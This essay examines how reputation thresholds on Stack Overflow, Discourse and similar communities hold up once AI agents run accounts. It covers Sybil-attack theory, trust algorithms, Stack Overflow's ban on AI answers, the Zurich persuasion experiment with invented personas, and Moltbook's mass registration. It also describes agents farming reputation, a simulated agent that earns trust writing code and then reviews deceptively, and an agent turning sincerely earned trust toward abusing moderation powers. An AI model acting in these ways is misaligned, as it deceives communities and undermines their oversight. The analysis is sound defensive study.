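# Reputation-earned privileges in communities that mix humans and AI agents

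## How reputation-earned privileges work

Many online communities give members more power as they build a good record. A newcomer can post, while a member with a longer record can vote, then edit other people's work, and eventually close or delete discussions. The practice has roots in rating systems such as the auction site eBay's, where buyers and sellers scored each other after a sale so that strangers could decide whom to deal with. Question-and-answer sites, forums and volunteer projects went further and used members' records to decide who could help run the community, whereas an eBay score gave a seller no authority over other sellers.

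That arrangement is based on the assumption that building a good record takes work. Programs built on AI models can now write answers and fix code cheaply and around the clock, and one person can run many of them. How much this matters depends on which powers the record unlocks and what the community relied on it to show.

### The climb on Stack Overflow

Members of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, earn points when other members vote for their questions and answers. An undated FAQ on Meta Stack Exchange, the forum where members discuss how Stack Overflow and its sister sites work, lists the privileges that points unlock. A member can put more than two links in a post at 10 points, vote other members' posts up at 15, comment anywhere at 50, and vote posts down at 125.

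After that, the thresholds are further apart. At 2,000 points, the member can edit anyone's posts without review. At 3,000, the member can vote to close a question to new answers. At 10,000, the member gets the moderator tools, and can see deleted posts and vote to delete a question two days after its closure. At 20,000, the member can also vote to delete answers with a negative score.

Reputation is a community's record of a member's past conduct. On Stack Overflow it is a score, but elsewhere it may be a history of accepted work or a set of endorsements from other members. A privilege threshold is the amount of reputation, such as 3,000 points, at which an account automatically gains a new power. Privileges can also be lost automatically. On Stack Internal, Stack Overflow's workplace product, a member who drops below a threshold loses the privilege at once, according to *Reputation and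 voting*.

Stack Overflow has tied privileges to reputation since its first year. In its post *I Move to Close This Question* (2008), the threshold for closing a question was already 3,000 points, and a member with that score could do it alone. The post presents closing as a check by experienced users on everyone else's votes. Other communities have built similar systems. On the repair site iFixit, a member can comment at 20 points, edit a post at 500 and delete a question or answer at 20,000. Apache Answer, software for running a question-and-answer site, has default thresholds, including 125 points to downvote.

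Discourse, a widely used forum program, bases privileges mostly on how much members visit and read. *Understanding Discourse Trust Levels* (Atwood, 2018) describes five levels, numbered 0 to 4. An account reaches level 1 by opening five topics, reading 30 posts and spending ten minutes on them. Level 2 requires visits on 15 days, an hour of reading, and a few replies and likes. To reach level 3, a member must have visited on half of the last 100 days, replied in ten topics and received 20 likes in that period, among other requirements. Members lose level 3 if their activity falls off. Only the forum's staff can grant level 4.

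Some accounts in these privilege systems now belong to AI agents. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions through an account, with or without a person approving each one. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. Stack Overflow (2026) shows this relation unusually clearly in Stack Overflow for Agents, a separate exchange it opened as a beta in June. The launch post shows an agent named JonnyFive with a badge marking it as an agent, next to the name and score of Prashanth Chandrasekar, who registered it. People claim their agents by logging in with their own Stack Overflow accounts, and the company ties the agent's performance to the person's standing. The site instructs agents to show each draft to their humans before publishing, but this check depends on the agent complying and the human paying attention.

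### Participation privileges and oversight powers

The powers on these ladders are either participation privileges or oversight powers. A participation privilege is a power over one's own contributions, such as posting, voting or proposing a change. An oversight power is a power over other members or their work, such as merging a change, deleting a post, banning someone or granting rights. The table compares the Stack Overflow values with the defaults in Discourse's *Trust Level Permissions Reference*. Any forum administrator can adjust the Discourse defaults.

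| Power | Stack Overflow | Discourse | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post more than two links | 10 points | Level 1 | Participation |
| Vote up or like a post | 15 points | Level 0 | Participation |
| Edit others' posts without review | 2,000 points | Level 4 | Oversight |
| Close a discussion | 3,000 points, by vote | Level 4 | Oversight |
| Delete others' posts | From 10,000 points, by vote | Moderators | Oversight |
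| Suspend a member | Moderators | Moderators | Oversight |

On Stack Overflow, a member with fewer than 2,000 reputation points can suggest a change to someone else's answer, which a reviewer then accepts or rejects. At 2,000 points, the member can change the answer directly. The privilege removes the need for another person's approval, though the member may be no more skilled at editing than before.

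Voting is harder to classify as participation or oversight. A single vote is a small opinion about a post, which makes it participation. But votes also build other members' reputation, so someone who controls enough of them can give an account oversight powers. One party can do this by running many identities that pass for independent members, which security researchers call a Sybil attack.

The two groups are worth separating because mistakes in them have different consequences. Other members can vote down, correct or delete a bad answer. But when an account with oversight powers deletes good answers or silences people who object, it interferes with the community's ability to correct mistakes. The community can still recover, but it needs someone with more authority to notice.

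Neither platform grants its strongest powers automatically. In *How to fix Stack Overflow*, lunarwatcher (2024) explains that the site's high-scoring members are "curators", while members elect a smaller group of moderators. Only moderators can use most of the moderation tools alone, or warn or suspend anyone. Discourse also leaves suspension to moderators, but it lets members earn some oversight powers through counted activity. When a level 3 member flags a level 0 member's post as spam, the software hides the post immediately, and flags from several level 3 members automatically silence the newcomer. Only a person can promote a member to level 4, which lets the member edit and close anything on the forum.

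Platforms have recently been lowering the thresholds for basic privileges. Stack Overflow (2025) introduced "free votes" for accounts that have not reached the 15 and 125 points required for ordinary voting. The company argued in its *Community Products roadmap update, November 2025* (2025) that reputation gates had once been a practical defence against spam but now kept newcomers from contributing. Stack Overflow (2026) then dropped the 20-point requirement for public chat rooms. According to Begeek's *Reddit change les règles* (2026), Reddit also wants communities to rely less on karma (its version of points) and account age, because both shut out many genuine newcomers, and more on its own systems for detecting abuse.

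Stack Overflow's changes concern commenting, voting and chatting, which are participation privileges. That seems to me... 

a sensible place to loosen the rules, since other members can still undo what a newcomer does. The harder question is what a score of 3,000 or 10,000 ought to buy.

### What a record is good for

A reputation score is evidence of skill, gives the member something to lose, and screens out people unwilling to spend the time earning it.

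Evidence of skill depends least on effort. A good answer fixes the bug regardless of who wrote it or how long it took, so an agent's run of good answers does show that the agent can answer questions. But the agent's operator can swap the underlying model or rewrite its instructions overnight without changing the score. And if a person has been posting an agent's answers as their own, the score is evidence of the agent's skill, but the person casts the votes to close questions.

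Even an honest human's reputation may be evidence of the wrong skill. In an exchange with Douglas on the site TopAnswers, Monica points out that a Stack Exchange member with 10,000 points can delete posts without ever having performed a moderation task. Codidact, another question-and-answer platform, tries to fix this. Under its *User Abilities (privileges)*, members who show that they can edit or moderate get more freedom to do that task. This makes the evidence more relevant but no harder to produce.

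A member who spent two years earning 10,000 points has reason not to abuse the privileges they bring, because a ban would destroy that work. The strength of this deterrent depends on how much work it would take a banned member to return with a new account of equal standing. If an agent can rebuild the account in a weekend, the ban destroys only a weekend of computing, however many points the account had. The same is true of accounts people built by hand, since a banned person can use an agent to build the next one.

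Screening fails for a related reason. Hundreds of hours of answering questions are tolerable, even pleasant, for someone who likes helping programmers, but tedious for someone who only wants the power to delete things, so the threshold separates the two. When agents do the work, neither person has to put in much effort, so the threshold no longer separates them. Reading time has the same weakness. Discourse (2026) told forum owners in May that some of their readers are now agents reading on someone's behalf. An agent using a logged-in account could accumulate reading time and posts read even if no person is interested in what it reads.

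Stack Overflow for Agents is partly a response to this. The company argues that plausible answers have become easy to generate but are still hard to check, so agents there earn reputation by verifying what others wrote. Verification is a reasonable place to look for work that still takes effort. But an agent can also easily report that a fix worked without running the code, unless somebody can tell whether it did.

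### The cost of coming back

A small calculation shows how much turns on replacement cost. Let G be what an abuser gains from one abuse, p the probability that the community catches it and bans the account, and c the cost of replacing that account. Each abuse brings in G and costs p × c on average. Repeated abuse therefore stops paying only if

p × c ≥ G.

If G = $500 and p = 0.5, the replacement cost must be at least $1,000. Counting by accounts gives the same answer. With an even chance of a ban after each abuse, an account lasts for two abuses on average and earns $1,000, so replacing it must cost at least that much.

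Now compare two ways of rebuilding the account. All these numbers are invented.

| | Human work | Agent work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replacement cost c | 300 hours at $30, or $9,000 | $20 of computing |
| Expected loss per abuse, p × c | $4,500 | $10 |
| Average result per abuse | $4,000 loss | $490 profit |

With human work, catching one abuse in 18 would be enough to cancel the abuser's gains, because $9,000 divided by 18 is $500. With agent work, the abuser would still clear $480 each time even if the community caught every abuse. Better detection would then help only if it stopped the abuse before the gain arrived.

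The calculation also explains why a cheap account may be acceptable for one purpose and dangerous for another. At p = 0.5, a $20 account deters any abuse worth $10 or less. A spam comment is probably worth less than that, but control over what goes into popular software could be worth so much that even the $9,000 account may be too cheap to deter abuse.

The $20 figure could be badly wrong for a given site. Agents need questions to answer, and new ones have become scarce on Stack Overflow. Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026) reports 1,304 new questions in July 2026, compared with about 207,000 in March 2014. Agents and humans would have to compete for those questions or add answers to old ones, then wait for votes from the remaining users.

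Waiting is a separate obstacle, because computing power cannot shorten the 50 days of visits that Discourse requires for level 3. However, an operator can put many accounts through the same 50 days and keep the spares for later. The operator can also have those accounts like one another's posts, since the 20 likes required can come from as few as four members.

The model leaves out most of what restrains ordinary people. A maintainer, the person with authority to accept or reject changes to a software project, may have colleagues who know their name and an employer who would hear about a scandal. Shame matters to many people even when no money is involved, and some abuses are crimes. A person can't escape these consequences by opening a new account, but an operator whom nobody can identify faces none of them. In the invented example, the consequences would have to be worth $980 to bring a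 $20 account up to the $1,000.

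## What theory says about reputation when identities are cheap

A ban works only if the community can recognise the banned person when they come back. Economists and computer scientists studied this problem long before AI agents had accounts, mostly for auction sites and file-sharing networks. Their models assume that one party can open as many accounts as it likes, as anyone who operates agents on an open forum can.

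### Why accounts cannot prove they are separate

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named the attack in which one party poses as many, and showed how hard it is to prevent. Douceur considers a network of computers that can identify each other only through messages. A computer might protect a file by asking five others to store copies. If all five identities belong to the same machine, the file is no safer than with one copy. Votes to close a question have the same weakness when one person controls the accounts that cast them.

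Without an authority that checks identities, a member can test other accounts directly or rely on what accepted accounts say about them. A direct test has to be a task that one party can't do for two accounts at once, such as a puzzle that takes all of a computer's power. Douceur proved that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate member can pass such a test for ρ accounts. If the puzzle takes an ordinary laptop one minute, someone with 500 times the computing power can solve 500 in that minute.

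The tests also have to happen simultaneously. Otherwise an attacker can pass for one account, then reuse the same computer to pass for the next, with no limit on the number of accounts. Stack Overflow's thresholds don't meet this condition. Accounts can reach 3,000 points at different times, so one operator can bring them over the threshold one after another.

Douceur describes a partial exception, in which a system requires each account to store data and can keep asking for parts of it indefinitely, so an attacker can't reuse the disk space for another account. Discourse's level 3 is somewhat similar, because members lose it when their activity drops. But the storage challenge takes up most of a computer's disk, and if a forum required most of its members' time, people would leave well before agents did.

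Vouching doesn't solve the problem either. If a network accepts any account that ten accepted accounts vouch for, an attacker who gets ten accounts accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with no more resources than an ordinary member can get extra accounts accepted if the honest members don't coordinate their tests. With 1,000 honest members, the attacker can present a different account to each group of ten, one group after another, and get 100 accounts accepted.

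An identification authority would avoid all this, and Douceur pointed out that many systems depend on one without acknowledging it. One storage network identified machines partly by their internet addresses, which central bodies allocate. A planned and unrelated privacy feature for internet addresses would have removed much of the network's protection against fake identities. Reputation thresholds arguably relied on human effort in a similar way, and AI models weakened that protection without any change to the forums' rules.

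### Why newcomers pay for cheap names

A community that can't recognise returning offenders can still treat every newcomer as a possible one. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out what a community loses by doing this.

In each round of their model, players from a large population meet in random pairs, and each player either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 unit each, and two cheats get nothing. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Cheating therefore earns a player 1 unit more than cooperating in that round, whatever the other player does. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave for good and new players replace them. Everyone can look up the full history of every name.

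When names are permanent, players can sustain full cooperation by refusing to cooperate with anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. But if players can freely change names, a cheat can take a new one and be welcomed as a newcomer. The whole population could deter rational cheats by threatening to stop cooperating forever after a single offence, but then one typing mistake, or one person who enjoys causing trouble, would end cooperation.

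A sturdier arrangement is for newcomers to pay dues. Newcomers cooperate with established players, who cheat them some of the time. Let q be the probability of that, and take α = 0.1, so that players stay for ten rounds on average. Someone who cheats and returns under a new name gains 1 unit immediately. In the next round, the cheat is still in the game with probability 0.9 and meets one of two kinds of partner:

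- Nine times in ten, the partner is an established player. The cheat gets −1 instead of 1 with probability q, an expected loss of 2q.
- One time in ten, the partner is a newcomer. An established player would have taken an extra unit with probability q, and the cheat has given up that chance.

The expected loss is

0.9 × (0.9 × 2q + 0.1 × q) = 1.71q,

which cancels the gain of 1 unit when q is about 0.585. Honest newcomers therefore have to accept bad treatment in more than half of their meetings with established players. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95.

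Friedman and Resnick proved that when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better than one that imposes dues on newcomers. Deterring misbehavior requires treating old names better than new ones, and the least wasteful way to do that is to take from newcomers and give to established players. The average loss is small partly because players who stay, unlike those who leave early, get some of their dues back from later newcomers.

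Similar customs already existed online. Some eBay sellers waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear but shipped to established buyers at once. When people traded cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation sent a card first. Holding a new member's edits for review is a mild version of these customs.

Dues deter only people who find them a burden. Friedman and Resnick describe this problem with entry fees, using an example in which poor players feel the full cost of a fee and wealthy players feel only a hundredth of it. To outweigh a wealthy player's 1-unit gain from cheating, the fee has to be about 111 units, allowing for the one-in-ten chance that the player leaves before paying again. But a poor player's whole stay is worth only 10 units, so the poor never join. If the fee is hours spent answering questions, an agent's operator is in the wealthy player's position, and a threshold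 high enough to deter the operator would drive out human volunteers.

Friedman and Resnick's remedy is an identifier that each person can get only once. A trusted intermediary would check each person's identity and certify one pseudonym for them in each social arena, such as a group of support forums. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature lets the intermediary certify the pseudonym without knowing it. Friedman and Resnick compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which transfers the signature to the letter. Members could still use ordinary pseudonyms, but others would refuse to cooperate with anyone who did. In the model, this restores full cooperation without excluding the poor.

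It does so by bringing back the central authority that Douceur found necessary. It also limits the number of accounts but doesn't control what runs them. A person could give the certified pseudonym to an agent, or sell it to someone who wants a second one. If the agent misbehaved, the person would at least lose their only chance of a good reputation in that community.

### Raising a score with fake accounts

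Most communities issue no such identifiers, and some calculate trust from members' votes or endorsements of each other. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, showed that no symmetric calculation can reliably stop people from improving their rank with fake accounts. A calculation is symmetric if it uses only the pattern of endorsements and ignores which account is which. Counting upvotes is symmetric, and so is the basic form of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which gives a link more weight when it comes from a highly ranked page.

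To prove this, suppose Rex has a low rank in a community of 100 members. Rex opens enough fake accounts to build a second community of 100, with endorsements in exactly the same pattern as the first. A symmetric calculation cannot tell the copy from the original, so Rex's copy of the top member ranks level with the real one. Loiseau's lecture slides, *Network Economics* (2016), give a stronger theorem that no symmetric ranking is safe even if the attacker can add only one account.

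A score can escape this result by starting from a particular member. One way to calculate it is maximum flow, which treats each endorsement as a pipe with a limited capacity. An account's score, as seen by a member named Ana, is the largest amount that could flow from Ana to that account through all the pipes together. Take a network with these endorsements:

- Ana trusts Ben with 5 units and Cho with 3.
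- Ben trusts Rex with 2.
- Cho trusts Dev with 1.
- Rex trusts Dev with 2.

Dev's score is 3, because 1 unit can arrive through Cho and 2 through Ben and Rex. Rex's score is 2. Now Rex opens ten fake accounts. Rex and each fake account trust each other with 5 units.

| Account | Trust received, before | Trust received, after | Flow from Ana, before | Flow from Ana, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
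| Ben | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cho | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Dev | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rex | 2 | 52 | 2 | 2 |
| Each fake account | – | 5 | – | 2 |

If the community added up the trust each account received, Rex would move from last place to first. But the flow from Ana doesn't change, because the only link into Rex's group, from Ben to Rex, carries 2 units. Advogato, an early community site for free-software developers, used flows of this kind, and *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies them to payments by AI agents.

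The fakes still help Rex. Each has a score of 2, so if that were enough to vote on closing discussions, Rex would have eleven votes. The community could prevent this by making the accounts share the flow when they vote, which would give all eleven a combined weight of 2.

Rex can also overtake Dev. Two of Dev's 3 units pass through Rex, who can move that endorsement from Dev to a fake account that nobody trusts. Dev's score then falls to 1, while Rex's stays at 2. If a privilege required a score of 3, Rex couldn't use fakes to earn it but could use one to make Dev lose it. PathRank, a method in Loiseau's slides, prevents this too. It ranks accounts by the length of their shortest path from the starting member, so anyone whose shortest path runs through Rex already ranks below Rex.

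### Whose viewpoint counts

Ana's scores are good enough for deciding what Ana reads. But giving an account power over everyone's posts requires a single decision for the whole community, so its members have to agree on which accounts to trust at the start.

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes a reputation algorithm that starts from a few members chosen in advance. It was designed for file-sharing networks in which malicious members offered corrupted files. Each member scores every other member by subtracting bad downloads from good ones. The algorithm sets negative scores to zero and divides the others by their total, so that the ratings each member gives add up to 1. This stops anyone from gaining influence by handing out enormous ratings.

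The algorithm then weights each rating by the rater's own score. Since those scores depend on other ratings, it starts with provisional values and repeats the calculation until they settle. A member's final score equals the share of time a random walker would spend at that member, if the walker chose each next member in proportion to the current member's ratings.

A group of cheats who rated only each other would trap the walker. At every step, therefore, the walker has a probability a of jumping back to one of the pre-trusted members:

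new scores = (1 − a) × scores passed on through ratings + a × fixed shares for pre-trusted members.

Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted members "essential" and warn that none must belong to a malicious group. They suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers. In their simulations, EigenTrust reduced bad downloads even when up to 70% of members worked together against it.

Fake accounts can still raise a score under EigenTrust, but only by a limited amount. Let a = 0.2, and suppose the walker would normally visit Rex once and move on. If Rex rates only a fake account, which rates only Rex, the walker goes back and forth between them until the next jump. The expected number of visits to Rex rises from 1 to 1 + 0.8² + 0.8⁴ + …, or about 2.8. Adding more fake accounts doesn't increase that number, because the walker makes only five stops on average before jumping away.

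EigenKarma, a prototype volunteers built for forums and chat servers, instead gives every member their own starting point for calculating trust. An upvote counts as a small amount of trust in the author, and some of that trust extends to the people the author has upvoted. Members see no overall score, only how much karma an account has received from people they trust directly or indirectly, so a million upvotes from accounts outside that network don't change what they see.

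Personal scores have drawbacks even for ordinary reading. Newcomers have no karma in anyone's view until somebody upvotes them. The system also reveals people's votes, because someone can open a blank account, upvote one member and see roughly whom that member trusts. Personal scores are less useful for oversight powers, since a site can't delete a post for one reader and keep it for another without splitting in two. One proposed use of EigenKarma is to grant privileges to people whom a forum's core team trusts. The core team then has the same role as EigenTrust's pre-trusted members, so the results depend on choosing that team well.

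### Are links to honest members scarce?

An attacker can open thousands of accounts alone but needs a real person's cooperation to link one of them to the honest part of a network. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) uses those links to limit how many fake accounts a network accepts.

In SybilGuard, each account sends a random route along the links between members, and a member accepts another account if their routes cross. Long routes among honest members are very likely to cross. A fake account's route can reach honest members only through one of the attacker's few links to them. Each account has a fixed rule for where routes go next, so routes that enter through the same link follow the same path from there. Ten thousand fakes behind one link therefore reach little more of the network than a few would.

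The number of accepted fakes depends on the number of links, not on how many accounts the attacker opens. With n honest members, SybilGuard accepts on the order of √n × log n fakes per link, which is a lot in a large network. Its successor, SybilLimit, uses many short routes instead of one long one and reduces the number of fakes per link to the order of log n. In experiments on a million-member network, Yu, Gibbons and colleagues (2008) found that SybilLimit accepted about 200 times fewer fakes than SybilGuard.

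These limits offer little protection if attackers can easily get links to honest people, as they can on some real social networks. Suppose an attacker's fake profiles send friend requests until 3,000 real people have accepted.

If a defence accepted ten fake accounts per link, those friendships could let in up to 30,000 fakes. However, accepting a friend request takes only a click, while SybilGuard's links are supposed to represent real trust between people. Someone who accepts a stranger's friend request might well refuse to vouch for the stranger's code.

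An agent can earn that stronger kind of link without deceiving anyone about its work. If it fixes a bug that has bothered a maintainer for months, the maintainer has a good reason to endorse it. One operator could run twenty such agents, each with its own satisfied colleagues, and nothing in SybilLimit would exclude any of them. Their fixes might all be good, but that wouldn't show that the accounts are independent. If all twenty voted together to close a discussion, the community would be counting one operator's opinion twenty times.

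### Trust earned and then misused

A single agent can do damage without fake accounts. Suppose Rex is an AI agent that does excellent work for Ben and Cho. Ben raises his trust in it from 2 units to 5, and Cho adds 3. The flow from Ana to Rex rises to 8, the highest score in the network, and all of that trust is sincere. If Rex then uses its new powers to delete good answers, this doesn't violate the maximum-flow theorem, which only limits what Rex can gain from fake accounts.

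Even permanent names may not deter a large enough betrayal. In Friedman and Resnick's game, a player can gain 1 unit by cheating in any round. With α = 0.1, an established player can expect about 9 units from all future rounds if everyone cooperates. A single betrayal worth 20 units would therefore leave the player better off, even if the community always recognised them and never cooperated with them again. Someone who controls a popular program could have such an opportunity.

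*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) addresses misuse more directly, with a protocol that limits the damage each malicious or incompetent user can do. A user's worst-case total loss grows more slowly than the number of interactions, so the average loss per interaction shrinks over time. Christiano's main example is people doing each other favours, where a person can tolerate one bad experience. But if the first malicious change to a community's software does all the damage, the community has no series of small losses to learn from.

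Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, simulated agents that earn trust in one job and abuse it in another. The malicious agents built a reputation by generating good code, with help from colluding raters, then moved to security review and did it badly. When one EigenTrust score covered all tasks, the attack succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 22% when agents were chosen at random. EigenTrust worked well in a simpler test where attackers stayed within one kind of task. Attacks there succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 14% under random choice, so the problem was using agents' record of writing code to judge whether they could be trusted to review it.

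Keeping a separate EigenTrust score for each task only brought the rate back to 22%, no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues got it down to 3% with a design that gives less weight to reputation from unrelated tasks and takes a deposit from agents after proof of fraud. But the simulation supplied that proof automatically, whereas a real community would have to discover the fraud first. The design also had a false-positive rate of 55%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that serious punishments would need an appeals process and human or institutional oversight.

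## Points earned from votes: Stack Overflow, Change My View and Moltbook

In the simulation where agents coded well and reviewed badly, the researchers decided how the raters would behave. On a real site, the raters are members, and the value of a score depends on why they vote. Stack Overflow's voters are mostly programmers looking for an answer that works. On Change My View, a debating forum on Reddit, people reward arguments that persuade them. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, many of the voters are programs. AI-written contributions have earned reputation on all three sites.

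### Stack Overflow bans AI-written answers

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By Monday, 5 December, the Stack Overflow moderators available that weekend had banned it. Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026), the current version of their announcement, keeps the original reasoning. ChatGPT's answers were often wrong, but they looked plausible and took almost no effort to produce. Many of the people posting them couldn't or wouldn't check them. People posted thousands of these answers, and spotting a bad one often took a careful read by an expert, so the volunteers who review posts could not keep up.

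The moderators decided that dealing with posts one at a time was too slow, so they sanction members for posting AI-written text, even if the text would otherwise be acceptable. The ban also covers using AI to reword an answer that a person wrote.

The moderators first called the ban temporary because they felt that those on duty one weekend had no right to impose a permanent rule. Members then voted overwhelmingly for the ban. The company let each site in its network choose a policy, but sites that allow AI-written text must treat it as someone else's work and require a reference.

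These reasons concern wrong answers and tired reviewers. A member of the Python language's forum raised a different worry in the thread *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*: people and bots could post AI answers to gain reputation or trust levels, then use the account to spam. This is reputation farming, which means contributing mainly to build standing to use or sell later. It works better with good answers, so better models make it easier.

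### Who may judge that a post is AI-written?

On 29 May 2023, Stack Exchange privately told moderators to stop suspending people for AI-generated content, and it published the full instruction two months later (Stack Exchange, 2023). Staff had run AI detectors on posts from before ChatGPT's release, which people must have written, and the detectors flagged 32% of them. The error rate rose to around 50% if a moderator accepted a flag from either of two detectors, and fell to about 12% if the moderator required several detectors to agree. Two detectors that each erred independently 32% of the time would give similar figures, 54% and 10%.

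Even a 12% false-positive rate is too high when people write most of the posts. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new answers are AI-written and the detectors agree that 80 of those are. They would also agree, wrongly, that 108 of the 900 human answers are AI-written, so most of the accused members would be innocent.

The company also compared each country's share of suspensions for AI use with its share of participation. Pakistan had 3.6 times as many suspensions as its participation would predict, Bangladesh 2.7 times and India 1.75 times, while the United States had 0.6 times. Staff blamed the detectors, which other research had found especially likely to misjudge writing by non-native English speakers. A commenter replied that people in some countries may have used ChatGPT more. Suspension rates alone can't show which explanation is right. That would require knowing, for a sample of suspended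 members, whether a person or an AI wrote their answers.

Under the instruction, moderators could accept only a member's voluntary admission as evidence of AI use. Text obviously copied from ChatGPT, such as a mention of its knowledge cutoff, counted as an admission, but writing style and suspiciously fast answers did not. Moderators could still suspend someone for posting many poor answers, as long as they based the suspension on the quality of the answers.

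A shorter public announcement a day later called for a "very strict standard of evidence", IT Brew (2023) reported, but did not explain how hard that standard would be to meet. On 5 June many moderators went on strike. In an open letter quoted by DevClass, they objected that they could no longer remove answers for being AI-generated "outside of exceedingly narrow circumstances", regardless of what the community had agreed. According to Tech Newsday's *Stack Overflow moderators strike over limited authority to remove AI-generated content* (2023), 15 of the site's 24 moderators took part, and the strikers switched off SmokeDetector, a tool that catches spam.

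For many of the strikers, the dispute was about authority as much as AI. In *Why I’m signing the Stack Overflow strike letter*, jlericson (2023) traced it to the company's removal of a moderator, Monica Cellio, in 2019, and argued that the company had failed in its obligations to the communities it hosts. lunarwatcher, one of the site's elected moderators, later said the company's decision had overruled a community consensus. The strikers won the main point. After negotiations, the company agreed to let moderators remove AI-generated posts (*AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, 2024).

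The settlement restored the moderators' power, but it didn't establish how often they were right when they judged that a machine had written an answer. Members trusted them enough to elect them, and many had made good contributions for years, but neither fact measures that accuracy. The company's detector test doesn't measure it either, because moderators could also use a member's posting history and their own knowledge of the subject.

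### The rules in 2026

The ban was still in force on 29 July 2026 and covered everything on the site except members' own profile text. Stack Overflow's help page *What is this site's policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence* warns that moderators will probably delete AI-written posts along with any reputation they earned. Repeatedly posting such content can lead to a suspension.

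Taking the points back makes sense if they are meant to reflect the member's own knowledge. But moderators can only do this for posts they recognise as AI-generated. A member who removes the obvious signs and checks that the code runs will probably keep the points, so the rule mostly penalises careless copying.

The policy still gives the low rate of correct answers as the main reason for the ban. That was a fair description of ChatGPT in 2022, but it is a much weaker argument against the models of 2026. The effort of checking answers is a longer-lasting reason. If 95% of 1,000 AI-written answers are correct, reviewers still have to read all 1,000 to find the 50 wrong ones, because those look as good as the rest.

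### Persuasion on Change My View

On Change My View, a member posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. A member whose mind changes awards a "delta" to the author of the reply that changed it. Readers can also vote comments up or down, which changes the author's karma.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team posted AI-written replies in these debates from dozens of accounts, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments on the forum, which had 3.8 million members, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* says the team tailored some replies to traits it had inferred about the person it was answering. Judged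 by deltas, the AI-written comments were three to six times as persuasive as people's, PC Gamer reported.

The experiment's 1,700 comments over four months averaged about 14 a day, or less than one a day per account if there were at least two dozen accounts. A limit on how often members can post would not have stopped the experiment. Ho (2025) reported that the forum's moderators found out because the researchers told them, as the study had planned.

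Some of the accounts had invented life stories. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). A reader may reasonably give more weight to a counsellor's view of trauma than to a stranger's, so some of the credit these accounts earned may have been for invented experience. The overall persuasion rate can't show how much.

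The researchers acknowledged breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and apologised. They argued that their question was important enough to justify breaking the rule, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unworkable. They said they had read every comment before posting to make sure it wasn't harmful. The moderators replied that they gladly help researchers who ask first, and that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's debates, without experimenting on anyone. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about what would happen to the forum once its members suspected each other of being bots.

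According to the moderators, a university ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning but defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. The university later told 404 Media that the results would not be published, and Reddit said it was considering legal action.

The experiment is strong evidence that a small team could use AI-written arguments and false identities to earn a community's highest form of praise repeatedly over months. It is weaker evidence about agents acting alone, because a person approved every comment.

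It doesn't show what the accounts would have done with power over others. None of them tried to become a moderator, and a delta doesn't let anyone delete comments or ban people. If one had applied, the moderators would have seen months of persuasive replies and perhaps a sympathetic biography. We don't know whether they would have asked for more.

### Mass registration on Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a forum modelled on Reddit, where agents post, comment and vote while people watch. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent working on its user's computer. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the user of such an agent installs a file of instructions, and the agent then downloads a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes and works through it. It reads the feed and may comment or post.

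Within days, Moltbook was advertising 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz then discovered that anyone on the internet could read the site's database, which listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site had no limit on how fast someone could register accounts and no way to tell whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. The AI Times reported that Wiz researcher Gal Nagli had his own agent register 500,000 accounts in a single run.

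If those accounts are among the 1.5 million, one demonstration created a third of the total, and the average of 88 agents per owner is a poor guide to the typical owner. The site's homepage later claimed more than 2.8 million agents, as a screenshot in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected posts until 9 March and found that they came from 120,811 accounts.

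For its first few days, Moltbook had no test to separate real members from copies, the kind of test Douceur had asked about. Until 1 February, outsiders could also edit any post, and Wiz warned that this put the votes and karma from that period in doubt.

### How concentrated Moltbook's karma became

Researchers usually measure this kind of inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when a single account has nearly everything. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) reports it for Moltbook's first 12 days. It was 0.601 for posts per account and 0.992 for upvotes received. The top 1% of accounts got 97% of all upvotes.

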